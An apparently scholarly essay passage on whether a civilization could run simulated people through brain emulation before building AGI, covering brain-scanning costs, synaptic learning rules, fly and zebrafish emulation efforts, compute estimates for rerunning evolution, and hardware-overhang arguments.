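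It is also doubtful that imitating a person's behaviour creates a conscious being. Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues judge their simulations by the answers the simulations give, and neither group claims that the simulations have experiences. Bostrom avoided assuming that behaving like a human is enough for consciousness, and *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) finds it plausible that sentience depends on a system's internal organisation, not just its behaviour.

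*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues that the characters language models play may have beliefs and desires of their own, because nobody can predict a conversation efficiently without attributing such states to them. The paper takes no position on whether the characters are conscious. It responds to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks it is an illusion that one character lasts through a conversation, because computers in different cities may produce successive replies, with only the transcript to connect them.

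*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) comes closest to claiming that such agents could have experiences. It relies on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a place in a small central workspace and is broadcast from there to the rest of the mind. The paper applies the theory to the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town from 2023. Each inhabitant keeps a written record of what it sees, believes and plans, and a language model uses the record to decide what the inhabitant does next. The paper concludes that the inhabitants are not plausibly conscious, because everything enters this record without competing for a place.

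But they think a simple redesign would be enough if the theory is right. Perception, beliefs and desires would each get a separate module, and only the highest-ranked items, perhaps fifty at a time, could enter the workspace. This would be no harder to program than Smallville, which ran on GPT-3.5, a model well short of AGI. A civilization might therefore be able to run large numbers of conscious characters before it had AGI. But characters who perceive their world only as text might not be human-like enough to count as simulated people. The civilization would also have had to develop language models first, which would put it well on the way to AGI.

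### Who runs the simulated world?

Brain emulation avoids this dependence on AI, but emulated people also need a world to live in. If they are to believe that world is real, something has to maintain the illusion without using too much computing power. In his 2001 paper, Bostrom gave this job to a "director" that tracks what everyone in the simulation believes. When someone is about to look through a microscope, the director fills in the missing detail. If someone notices a mistake, the director edits that person's brain or goes back a few seconds and reruns the scene.

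Reading beliefs directly from an emulated brain would require understanding how the brain works, which emulation itself does not. The director could instead track people's eyes, hands and instruments, and fill in whatever they might be able to detect. This doesn't require great intelligence, but it takes more computing than reading beliefs would, because the director also fills in the many details that people ignore.

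Laboratories are harder to simulate. A cubic micrometre of water, about the volume of a bacterium, contains some 10^11 atoms. Simulating them all in real time, with as many operations per atom as before, would take 10^29 operations per second, as many as emulating a hundred billion people. The director could fake the readings of familiar types of instrument with programs that human scientists had written in advance. If a simulated scientist tried something new, the operators could pause the whole simulation while they worked out the result, and nobody inside would notice. Such pauses might be rare with a thousand simulated people, but with a billion, somebody would nearly always be doing something the operators had to work out, and the simulation might hardly ever run.

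If someone notices a mistake in the simulation, editing it out of their memory would require detailed knowledge of how brains store memories, and the editor would also have to find everyone that person had told. Running the scene again requires only saved copies and a way to tell that somebody has noticed. The extra computation depends on how much has to be rerun. If each of a billion people notices one mistake in a 50-year life, someone notices a mistake about every 1.6 seconds. If the operators rerun ten seconds of the whole world each time, they compute about 11.6 seconds for every 1.6 seconds of progress, which is about seven times as much computation. If they can rerun only the person concerned and a few people nearby, the extra computation is negligible. But if astronomers discover a mistake by comparing records made decades apart, the operators may have to rerun decades.

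None of these tasks clearly needs AGI, although a superintelligent director would waste much less computing on them. A civilization that can emulate people can also emulate its operators. One emulated supervisor for every ten inhabitants would add about 10% to the computing needed to run the brains, and would provide human judgement without any engineered general intelligence. In general, less intelligent operators need more computing, because they must simulate details that nobody will notice and rerun scenes they could have got right the first time. This extra computing might be small compared with what the brains need in a simulated medieval village, but it could be far larger than that in a world full of working scientists.

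## Could brain emulation arrive before AGI?

To simulate people by copying brains without first building AGI, a civilization has to learn how to copy them before anyone builds AGI. On Earth, AGI will probably come first. Biologists can map the wiring of a fly's brain but not yet a mouse's, and nobody has made a faithful working copy of any brain, even that of a worm with 302 neurons. But some forecasts for the two technologies overlap, and a civilization with different priorities or different brains might develop brain emulation first.

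Emulating a brain involves scanning its wiring and finding the rules for how neurons respond to signals and change with experience. Without those rules, nobody can run the scanned wiring as a simulation.

### Scanning a brain

Every practical method of tracing the synapses of a whole brain works on dead tissue. Technicians soak the brain in chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into thin slices and photograph each one. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images must show details about 15 nanometres across, several thousand times thinner than a hair.

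Electron microscopes can show that much detail, but they are slow. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, which estimated that 20 of them would need about five years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so:

20 microscopes × 5 years × 2,400 = 240,000 microscope-years

A newer method, expansion microscopy, enlarges the tissue by soaking it in a gel that swells to about 20 times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, but in swollen tissue they can show details that were originally about 10 nanometres across.

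The best demonstration so far imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, longer than electron microscopy would take. Some light microscopes already collect images 56 times faster, but not yet sharply enough to trace neurons. If engineers can make those images sharp enough without losing speed, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

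A one-year scan would then take 16,000 microscopes, costing around $4 billion, and one or two thousand laboratory workers. Finishing in three months would take four times as many of both. The scan could not be much faster than that, because preserving, swelling and staining the tissue takes several weeks no matter how many microscopes are available.

Imaging takes more work if an emulation also requires data on which proteins sit at each synapse. Fluorescent antibodies can label about five kinds of protein at a time, and researchers have reached about 20 by staining the same tissue repeatedly. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. At five per round, even a hundred labels would mean imaging the whole brain 20 times, which brings the total back up to 320,000 microscope-years.

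The images of one human brain would fill about 10^21 bytes, a sixteenth of all the world's digital storage in 2025. Nearly all of that image data is redundant. The finished wiring diagram would take up only two petabytes, at about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses.

Extracting that diagram has been the most expensive step. According to Schons, it can take a person 40 hours or more to correct the tracing of a single mouse neuron. At that rate, correcting 86 billion human neurons would take 1.7 billion years of full-time work. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, reduces human correction about eightyfold, which still leaves 21 million years of work. Many experts expect better software to eliminate most of that too.

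Neuron-tracing software is a narrow kind of AI. A civilization that banned AI research very early, to give itself time to scan brains, might therefore ban a tool it needed. A method from the American non-profit E11 Bio partly avoids this problem by making neurons easier to trace. It gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up under the microscope as a distinct colour.

If software takes over the correction, Schons expects the first complete mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars. Simply scaling that up gives about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each one after it. These figures assume present costs for microscopes and storage, so the faster light microscopes could make the maps much cheaper.

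A civilization could start a billion simulated people from one brain scan, though they would all begin with the same memories and personality. A few thousand scans would make the population more varied.

### Learning how neurons work and change

Neurons change on several timescales. Within milliseconds, a neuron adds up the signals reaching it and fires or does not. Biologists have had good equations for this since the 1950s. Over seconds, a busy synapse temporarily weakens or strengthens. Over minutes and hours, some synapses change in lasting ways, and over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Slower changes involve more molecular machinery and are less well understood.

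Most large brain models include only the fast processes and keep the connections fixed, so a person emulated with one could not learn. If a simulated woman hears a stranger's name, she may repeat it while the signals last, but once they die away, her network is exactly as it was before she met the stranger. She might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but she could not live a normal life without forming lasting memories.

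To let her learn, the programmers need a rule for how each synapse changes. In a simple one based on laboratory experiments, the change in a synapse's strength, Δw, depends on which of its two neurons fires first:

Δw = A × e^(−t/τ) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −B × e^(−t/τ) if the receiving neuron fires first

Here t is the time between the two firings, and A, B and τ are constants that experimenters fit to their measurements. τ is often around 20 milliseconds. A synapse gets stronger if its signal arrives just in time to help make the next neuron fire, and weaker if it arrives just too late.

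Rules like this one describe what synapses did in particular experiments, and nobody knows whether they hold in a brain during ordinary life. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect what people learn, but the equations above have no terms for them.

Better rules are hard to find because researchers would have to look at the same synapse before and after it changes. A scan detailed enough to show its structure and molecules destroys the brain, so they can look only once. They could scan a second animal at a later stage of learning, but it would have different synapses and a different past. Microscopes that image living brains reach only about a millimetre deep and cannot measure every synapse even there.

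The usual workaround is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and preserve some after a minute, others after an hour, and so on. A million such measurements might cost $100 million. If working out the rules took a hundred million measurements, the cost would be $5–10 billion, about as much as the lower estimates for scanning a human brain. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, and neurons in a dish may not behave as they do in a brain. Researchers could instead simulate synapses molecule by molecule, but with present methods each measurement would cost at least a thousand times more.

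A single scan can still help when researchers already know a lot about a circuit. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a study of the elephantnose fish, which navigates by electric signals. A team led by Columbia University combined a map of part of the fish's hindbrain with other data to produce the most complete account so far of how a vertebrate brain circuit learns. But this circuit has one function, predicting sensory signals, and a human brain has a great many circuits with different functions.

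Mistakes in these rules could matter more than gaps in the scan. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, but small chemical changes throughout the brain can affect memory and mood, as sedatives and antidepressants do. An emulated person with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and then gradually change, as if permanently drugged.

In a mass simulation, an emulated person could become different from the person whose brain was copied, so long as she stayed sane. Staying sane is an easier standard than faithful copying, but she would have to meet it for a whole lifetime.

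### From worms to humans

Biologists published the neural wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but forty years later nobody can emulate the worm. Schons reports that the best recordings cover about half of its neurons while it is held still and fewer than a third while it crawls, partly because it swings its head too fast for the software to follow. BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced models, crawls realistically but has fixed connections and can't learn.

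Mapping has advanced much faster than recording. A complete map of a female fly's brain came out in 2024. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. In September, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, working with Google, published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and has more neurons than any earlier map, according to Januszewski and Jain.

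In March 2026, the head of Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In its video, a virtual fly walks towards some banana, stops to clean off dust and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. When the virtual fly touches sugar, for example, the program activates the matching taste neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then converts the activity of a few chosen neurons into commands such as "walk forward" or "eat". The body carries these out, and the cycle starts again.

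*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the body model could already walk and groom. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and Eon's fly has none of them. The article argues that the video would look much the same if three simple rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) replaced the entire brain. Eon itself concedes that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

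Soon afterwards, a University of Washington team made the same point by experiment. According to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, the team connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination, and the worm's network learned to move the fly. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that anyone has emulated a brain. A convincing emulation would have to match the living brain's activity and respond correctly to situations its makers had not prepared for.

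Young zebrafish offer a better test because they are transparent, so researchers can watch their neurons fire. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a project in which Janelia, Harvard and Google recorded brain activity in a six-day-old larva as it behaved, then mapped the wiring of the same animal's roughly 140,000 neurons. The map is still being corrected, which will take about 35 years of human work in total, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Researchers can use the combined data to check whether a model built from the fish's wiring predicts how its neurons fired.

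No one has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. An American government programme aims to scan a thirtieth of one by 2028, and detailed models cover pieces such as 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex. Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's fly emulation left out so much that this target is weak evidence of when a real mouse emulation will exist.

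The only human brain simulation is the one by Lu and colleagues. It had the right number of neurons, but the connections between them were largely guesswork. They were based on an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and MRI is far too coarse to show single cells. Each neuron also had an average of only 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

### When might it arrive?

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human model by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human model could take another 20 to 50 years, possibly arriving as late as the end of the century. It would also be a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, which might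 be enough for mass simulation but wouldn't let a particular person be uploaded.

Whether brain emulation could arrive before AGI depends largely on whether it requires recording the activity of whole brains. Researchers can now record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Recording a whole human brain would take about 17 trillion measurements per second, some 860,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the capacity to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, closing the gap would take around 85 years.

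Schons's date therefore relies instead on using a dead neuron's shape and molecules to infer how it behaved when it was alive. He describes this approach as speculative and surprisingly little explored. Experiments on flies and fish should show whether it works, because researchers can compare the predictions with recordings from those animals. If it fails, his date of the late 2040s looks much too early.

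An older forecast gave a later date. Anders Sandberg's median estimate for the arrival of brain emulation was 2064, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* This is compatible with Schons's estimate, because Sandberg was giving the date by which he thought success was as likely as not, while Schons was describing what could happen if things went well.

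The slower forecasts for AGI overlap with forecasts for brain emulation, though people who expect AGI within five or ten years often conclude that there is no overlap. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about the same.

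But this comparison favors emulation, because it sets an optimistic date for emulation against median dates for AI. The panel's milestone is also more demanding than AGI, since an AI could do nearly all human cognitive work without outperforming nine in ten professionals at every job. However, the medians are based on the assumption that the milestone is reached this century, which makes AI look closer than it would if they allowed for the milestone being reached later or never.

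Recent evidence also suggests that the panel's forecasts of AI progress are too slow. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. No measure of brain emulation has improved nearly as fast.

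For emulation to arrive before AGI on Earth, AI progress would probably have to stall for decades. Someone might give a one in five chance that AGI takes until after 2060, and a one in three chance that emulation would come first in that case. That makes about 7%, plus a little for the chance that emulation comes first even if AGI arrives by 2060.

A 7% chance that humanity develops emulation before AGI doesn't mean that 7% of civilizations do. If AGI is easier to develop, it may come first nearly everywhere. If 7% of civilizations did develop emulation first, that would be more than enough for the simulation argument, in which even f_p = 0.0001 can matter.

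### The case for emulation first

Robin Hanson has long expected brain emulation to arrive before AGI. He argues that writing software as capable as a human mind might take centuries. Since emulation needs no theory of intelligence, its developers can make steady progress just by improving their scans, neuron models and computers.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson supported this with an informal survey. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialties had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5–10% of the way, and saw no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation might take about one.

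AI has since advanced far faster than those answers suggested. The researchers were judging separate specialties, such as vision or planning, but one method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, later transformed many of them at once. Progress in emulation has also been uneven in the 40 years since the worm's wiring diagram. Hanson may still be right that writing a mind by hand is difficult, but AI developers found that they could train systems instead.

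As of 2024, Hanson still expected emulated people to arrive before other forms of cheap AGI, according to AISafety.info. An expensive AGI could still come first, and it could be just as dangerous for a civilization that fears AGI. Early emulations would also be expensive. At about $2 per chip per hour, the 20,000 chips for one person would cost $40,000 an hour.

### What could reverse the order elsewhere?

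Another civilization might spend its money differently. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that basic neuroscience has received roughly half a billion dollars a year worldwide over the past 20 years, and say that everyone who works specifically on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room. AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even at ten times the cost Schons expects, a human emulation would take no more than about a year of AI spending.

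Money would speed up some steps much more than others. A civilization can buy 16,000 microscopes, but it still has to wait for neurons to mature, test its methods on small animals before larger ones, and train thousands of specialists. Schons doubts that even AI would dramatically speed up the whole process, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps. Heavy funding would therefore help most if it began decades before anybody was close to AGI.

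A civilization would also need a motive other than profit to emulate brains before building AGI. At $40,000 an hour, an emulated professional would cost perhaps 200 times as much as a living one. But a society that cared more than ours about curing brain disease or escaping death might pay anyway, as might a dying ruler.

Slower AI progress could also let emulation arrive first, but only if the slowdown were specific to AI. Emulation needs huge numbers of chips and good tracing software, so a civilization that was bad at computing would be slow to develop both emulation and AI. Human engineers trained language models on an enormous stock of digitised writing. A species that kept few written records would lack that training data and might find AGI harder to build, but its brains would be no harder to scan. An enforced pause in AI development would also give emulation more time, as long as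 the pause lasted.

Biology could make a difference too, though not in the most obvious way. A smaller brain sounds easier to scan, but the work depends on the number of points the microscope has to record:

number of points = volume of the brain / (width of the finest detail)^3

If everything in a brain were half as wide, its volume would be an eighth as large, but the microscope would have to record eight times as many points in each cubic millimetre, so the total number of points would be the same. A species would gain more from having fewer synapses, if it could be intelligent with fewer.

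Transparency would help more than either. Researchers can watch nearly all of a young zebrafish's brain at work because it is transparent, but only a small part of a mouse's, because light scatters before it gets far into an opaque brain. If an intelligent species had transparent brains, or thin, flat ones, its biologists might watch most of their own neurons firing for weeks at a time and see how learning changed them. They could then skip much of the work that makes human emulation look so distant. But they would also learn a great deal about how a mind learns, and engineers might use that knowledge to build AGI before anybody had finished an emulation.

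## Would the means of simulation make AGI easy to build?

A civilization that wants to simulate people needs a great deal of computing power and a detailed science of the brain. Given enough computing power, its engineers might find a general intelligence by trial and error, without understanding it. They might also learn enough about the brain to build its way of learning into ordinary software before they could copy a person. Blind trial and error would take far more computing than simulating a billion people, but the chips that simulate people can also train AI by methods that need less computing. How much brain science would help is harder to assess, and researchers disagree about it.

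### Rerunning evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence through random changes that spread because they helped animals survive and reproduce. No one had to understand how intelligence works. Programmers can run a similar search by generating many slightly different programs, testing them, and making altered copies of the best. On a large enough scale, this might produce a mind as capable as a human one.

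Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how large the scale would have to be. They counted only the cost of running the animals' nervous systems. There are about 10^19 insects in the world, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24 insect neurons. Adding a factor of ten for all other animals gives 10^25. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so the search would cover at most a billion years of evolution, and they supposed that it had to finish in one:

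speed needed = 10^25 neurons × (1 to 10^10) FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9 ≈ 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s

The computation needed per neuron varies so much because a program can treat whole groups of neurons as units or divide each neuron into many compartments. The paper gives a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, but its inputs imply a low end of 10^34, a thousand times higher. Over a year, the corrected range comes to between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

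Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, arrived at a total just below that range. ("TAI" is transformative AI.) Cotra multiplied the time since the first animals with neurons by the number of operations that all the world's nervous systems perform per second:

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

An H100 performs about 10^11 operations per joule on the irregular arithmetic of brain models, so the search would take about 10^30 joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in 44 minutes, and it would be enough to simulate every human life so far about 500 times on the same chips. The machine that simulates a billion people would need more than two million years to complete the search. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could perform 10^41 operations in a tenth of a second, but it would need a century if the search required the number of operations at the top of the corrected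 range.

Nobody would have to repeat evolution exactly, though. Natural selection put much of its effort into things other than intelligence, such as the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. It also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Engineers could avoid this waste and set their programs a series of steadily harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell. Starting from Cotra's figure, the savings would change the time needed as follows:

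| Saving over natural evolution | Operations needed | Time on a thousand-person machine | Time on a billion-person machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 | 2.4 trillion years | 2.4 million years |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 24 million years | 24 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 240 years | 2 hours |

A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is hard to believe, because a single chip could then finish the search in under three minutes, and programmers who have run evolutionary searches for decades would presumably have noticed. A saving of ten orders of magnitude is harder to rule out, and it would make the search easy for a civilization that could simulate a billion people.

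### What the estimate leaves out

Both estimates leave out the animals' surroundings. If the engineers used as much computing power for the environment as for the nervous systems, the total would only double, and each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^10 operations per second. A square ten metres across would get 2 × 10^12, less than a gaming graphics card provides, which might be enough for simple physics. But most animals are tiny, and if some 10^21 worms and other small creatures each needed 10^11 operations per second to simulate realistic surroundings, the total would be ten million times higher than for the nervous systems alone.

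Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. An artificial world that rewarded abstract reasoning might work better and require much less computation. Robots could evolve in the real world without simulated physics, but nobody can speed up the real world, so important steps might take millions of years. A civilization that already knew how to build convincing worlds for simulated people would have a head start on building an artificial world to evolve intelligence.

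Extra chips also can't speed up evolution by running successive generations at the same time, because each generation depends on the one before it. A worm's nervous system fits on a single chip and could run much faster than in life, but a detailed emulation of a human brain on AI chips could run at no more than about five times normal speed. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. Repeating the evolution since then at five times normal speed would take over a million years, so the engineers would need much simpler model neurons or creatures that grew up much faster.

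A more basic objection is that evolution may have been lucky. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in a billion planets with animals. The people on that planet would see that evolution had produced intelligence, just as they would if it did so on every planet. They could not conclude from their own existence that rerunning evolution would work, and they might have to rerun it a billion times.

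Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from the fact that they exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if she were picked at random from all observers, or from some class of them. Every evolved observer finds that evolution produced intelligence, so she can't infer from this how hard intelligence was to evolve. The self-indication assumption adds that she should favor theories on which many observers exist, because she exists. If she starts out undecided between intelligence evolving on most planets with life and on one in 10^1000 of them, she should end up thinking the first is 10^1000 times as likely. Almost no evidence from biology could overturn that conclusion, which is a good reason to be wary of the assumption.

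Those who reject it need evidence that their own existence doesn't guarantee. Octopuses use tools and remember what they learn, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from apes. Evolution got from very simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals several times on one planet, which human existence didn't require. But all these animals inherited their neurons from the same source, so the evolution of neurons could still have been a rare accident. None of these animals reached human-level intelligence either, although humans may have prevented that by getting there first.

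The timing of human evolution is also informative. A "hard step" is one that would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n hard steps, most planets that complete them do so late. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that have succeeded by time t is:

share = (t / T)^n

Humans appeared about 4.4 billion years into a habitable period of perhaps 5.5 billion. Shulman and Bostrom report a case worked out by Robin Hanson, in which intelligence requires seven hard steps. Since (4.4/5.5)^7 is 0.21, about a fifth of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. With a hundred hard steps, the share would be about one in five billion. Under the same model, more than one hard step is unlikely to have occurred since humans and chimpanzees separated.

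Human intelligence therefore probably did not depend on hundreds of lucky accidents after the first brains evolved. It could still have depended on one or two, and even one can be so improbable that a planet-sized computer could not complete the search.

### Surplus hardware

Engineers already have a much cheaper search than evolution. To train a neural network, they measure its errors and adjust all its connections slightly in the direction that reduces them, whereas evolution tries changes at random. Cotra estimated the cost of training a transformative AI system this way with the formula:

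training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs per second of its own experience, about 10^16 on Cotra's central estimate. H is the number of seconds of experience it needs to find out whether it has done well. K × P^α is the number of these periods of experience it needs, which grows with the number of adjustable connections, P. K and α are constants fitted to results from smaller systems. Nobody knows what H should be. The system might learn from feedback every second, or some skills might take years to show results. Depending on H, Cotra's median estimates range from 10^31 to 10^38 operations, using the methods of 2020.

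Training can use the H100's full advertised speed. At that speed, a thousand-person machine would perform 10^31 operations in 16 years, and a billion-person machine would perform them in under ten minutes. Even 10^38 operations would take the larger machine only about 160 years.

The low estimate now looks too high for much of what an AGI would do. If all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had spent a year training one model, they would have performed about 6 × 10^29 operations, so no model trained by then can have used anywhere near 10^31. Yet within a year an AI agent scored 41% on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from real freelance projects. A machine that could simulate a thousand people would have about as many chips as the world had at the end of 2025, so a civilization that owned one and knew how to train neural networks would probably be close to AGI.

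If the civilization did not know how to train AGI, its hardware would make the discovery easier. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his reasons for being wary of fast progress in hardware. With more computing power, researchers need to understand less, because they can make up for worse algorithms with brute force. Small groups can also compete, and Bostrom expects them to be less careful than large ones.

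The surplus computing power would also let a civilization run many AI systems once it discovered how to build AGI, because emulation is an inefficient way to get intelligent work out of a computer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that the 20,000 chips needed to emulate one person could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A machine that could emulate a thousand people could therefore run 1.25 to 2.5 million copies as soon as somebody had a suitable model. AI researchers call this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". The civilization would have little time to react, because nobody would need to build new computers before AGI became powerful.

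### AI modelled on the brain

A human child learns to think with very little computing by these standards. Another of Cotra's estimates counts only the computing that one brain does from birth to age 32, according to a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI. At 10^15 operations per second, that comes to about 10^24 operations. The 20,000 chips that emulate one person could do that many in 14 hours.

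Evolution used 10^17 times as much computation as a child uses to learn. A child can learn with so little because evolution has already designed the brain. If neuroscientists can work out that design from the brain, engineers don't have to search for it again. They might build an AGI with a small fraction of the hardware that emulation requires.

Bostrom argues against rushing into brain emulation because the attempt could lead to AGI first. People who try to emulate a brain will learn some of its principles, and somebody may use those to engineer "neuromorphic" AI before anyone has emulated a person. Bostrom considers this the most dangerous route to AGI because engineers could not design such software to be easy to understand, as they might if they started from scratch. It would also lack the human values that an emulated person inherits.

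Eth agrees about the danger, and his comparison of three routes to AGI shows why it would be hard to avoid. Software designed from scratch requires hardware and AI research, while neuromorphic AI requires hardware and neuroscience. Emulation also requires hardware and neuroscience, and Eth expects it to need probes inside living brains as well. Anyone close to emulating a person would therefore have nearly everything needed for neuromorphic AI, except perhaps an understanding of how the brain's parts work together.

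Eth hopes that better probes would favor emulation over neuromorphic AI, which does not depend on them. But he also expects them to be very useful to neuroscience generally. A probe that can record changes in synapses while an animal learns would help emulation researchers get the details right, but it would also give AI developers direct evidence of how the brain learns. It isn't obvious which group would benefit first.

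### Would working parts come before a working person?

Emulation research would almost certainly produce working parts of a brain before a whole person, because some parts are much harder than others. A neuron's firing is easier to model than its slower changes, and some regions are easier to reach than others. Researchers will probably succeed with the easier parts years before the rest.

AI developers could use those parts without waiting for the rest. Emulators need learning rules that closely match the brain's to keep the emulated person sane, but developers need only rules that help software learn, and can use machine learning to fill in whatever neuroscientists haven't worked out. A developer might take a partial emulation of a mouse's cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, make it many times larger, and train it on human tasks. This might produce an AGI, though it would be neither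 a mouse nor a person.

A cautious project might try to copy brains without understanding them. But researchers who can copy a whole cortex can also copy a small piece of one, and other people can train that piece as part of an AI system. The project would also have to test its models on small pieces of brain before using them to simulate a person.

Some partial emulations would be harmless. One that behaved like a person for 30 seconds but could not form lasting memories would be no more useful to most AI developers than the language models they already have. The dangerous parts are probably the slow processes by which a brain learns new ideas, but a simulated person would need those too in order to live a normal life.

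The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that a complete map of the brain's wiring would do little to speed up AGI. He thinks that the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms. A map of an adult's cortex mostly records what those algorithms have learned, much as the connections of a trained neural network record the results of its training. It would be hard to work out the training method from those connections alone. Neuroscientists have also studied small pieces of cortex in great detail, and Byrnes doubts that a map of the whole would add much.

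Byrnes thinks a map would help far more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, two older regions that contain hundreds of specialised circuits for innate drives. He wants researchers to learn how those circuits make people care about one another before anyone builds an AGI that learns as the cortex does. Developers might then be able to give that AGI similar feelings.

This is a good defence of mapping, but Byrnes does not extend it to the rest of emulation. He expects that people trying to emulate a brain would come to understand its learning algorithms well enough to build AGI, and somebody would build it before the emulation was ready. If a complete map of a human brain already existed when they reached that understanding, he thinks emulation might arrive at nearly the same time as AGI. Even then, AI developers could replace any missing piece with something artificial, while the emulators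 might find that their map lacked information they needed.

### Would it make much difference?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* takes a calmer view. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the ratio of the new money to each year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

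3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

With lower and higher values for both percentages, the answer runs from 0.2 to 4 days.

The 3% is based partly on history. The post lists 20 major advances in deep learning and counts only two that depended directly on neuroscience: the neural network (1958) and convolutional networks, which recognise images (1989). According to the post, the world spends perhaps $100–200 billion a year on AI research and only $2–4 billion on neuroscience that studies how brains compute. If neuroscience were a much better source of ideas than its budget suggests, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it.

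People who fear partial emulations can accept this history but think AI developers have taken little from neuroscience because neuroscientists don't yet understand enough to be worth copying. In their view, successful emulation research would change that, so the past 60 years would be a poor guide. The post allows for this in a separate calculation, which assumes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery about the brain that saves five years. On average, that would speed up AI progress by 10%, about three times the central estimate.

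Such a discovery is more likely to matter if AI developers run out of other ideas. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argues that if computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion don't produce AGI, larger ones probably won't be worth the money. Developers might then need new insights to build AGI, some of which might come from the brain. AI has kept improving quickly so far, which makes that situation less likely on Earth.

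The estimate of a day also assumes a programme costing $100 million, which would not be enough to emulate anyone. Schons expects a first human model to cost tens of billions. The same formula gives about 230 days for a $30 billion programme and more than six years for one costing ten times as much. These larger figures are less reliable, because a programme of that size would be far larger than all the other relevant neuroscience, not a small addition to it. But they suggest that an effort large enough to succeed could bring AGI much closer, even if neuroscience matters as little to AI as the post supposes.

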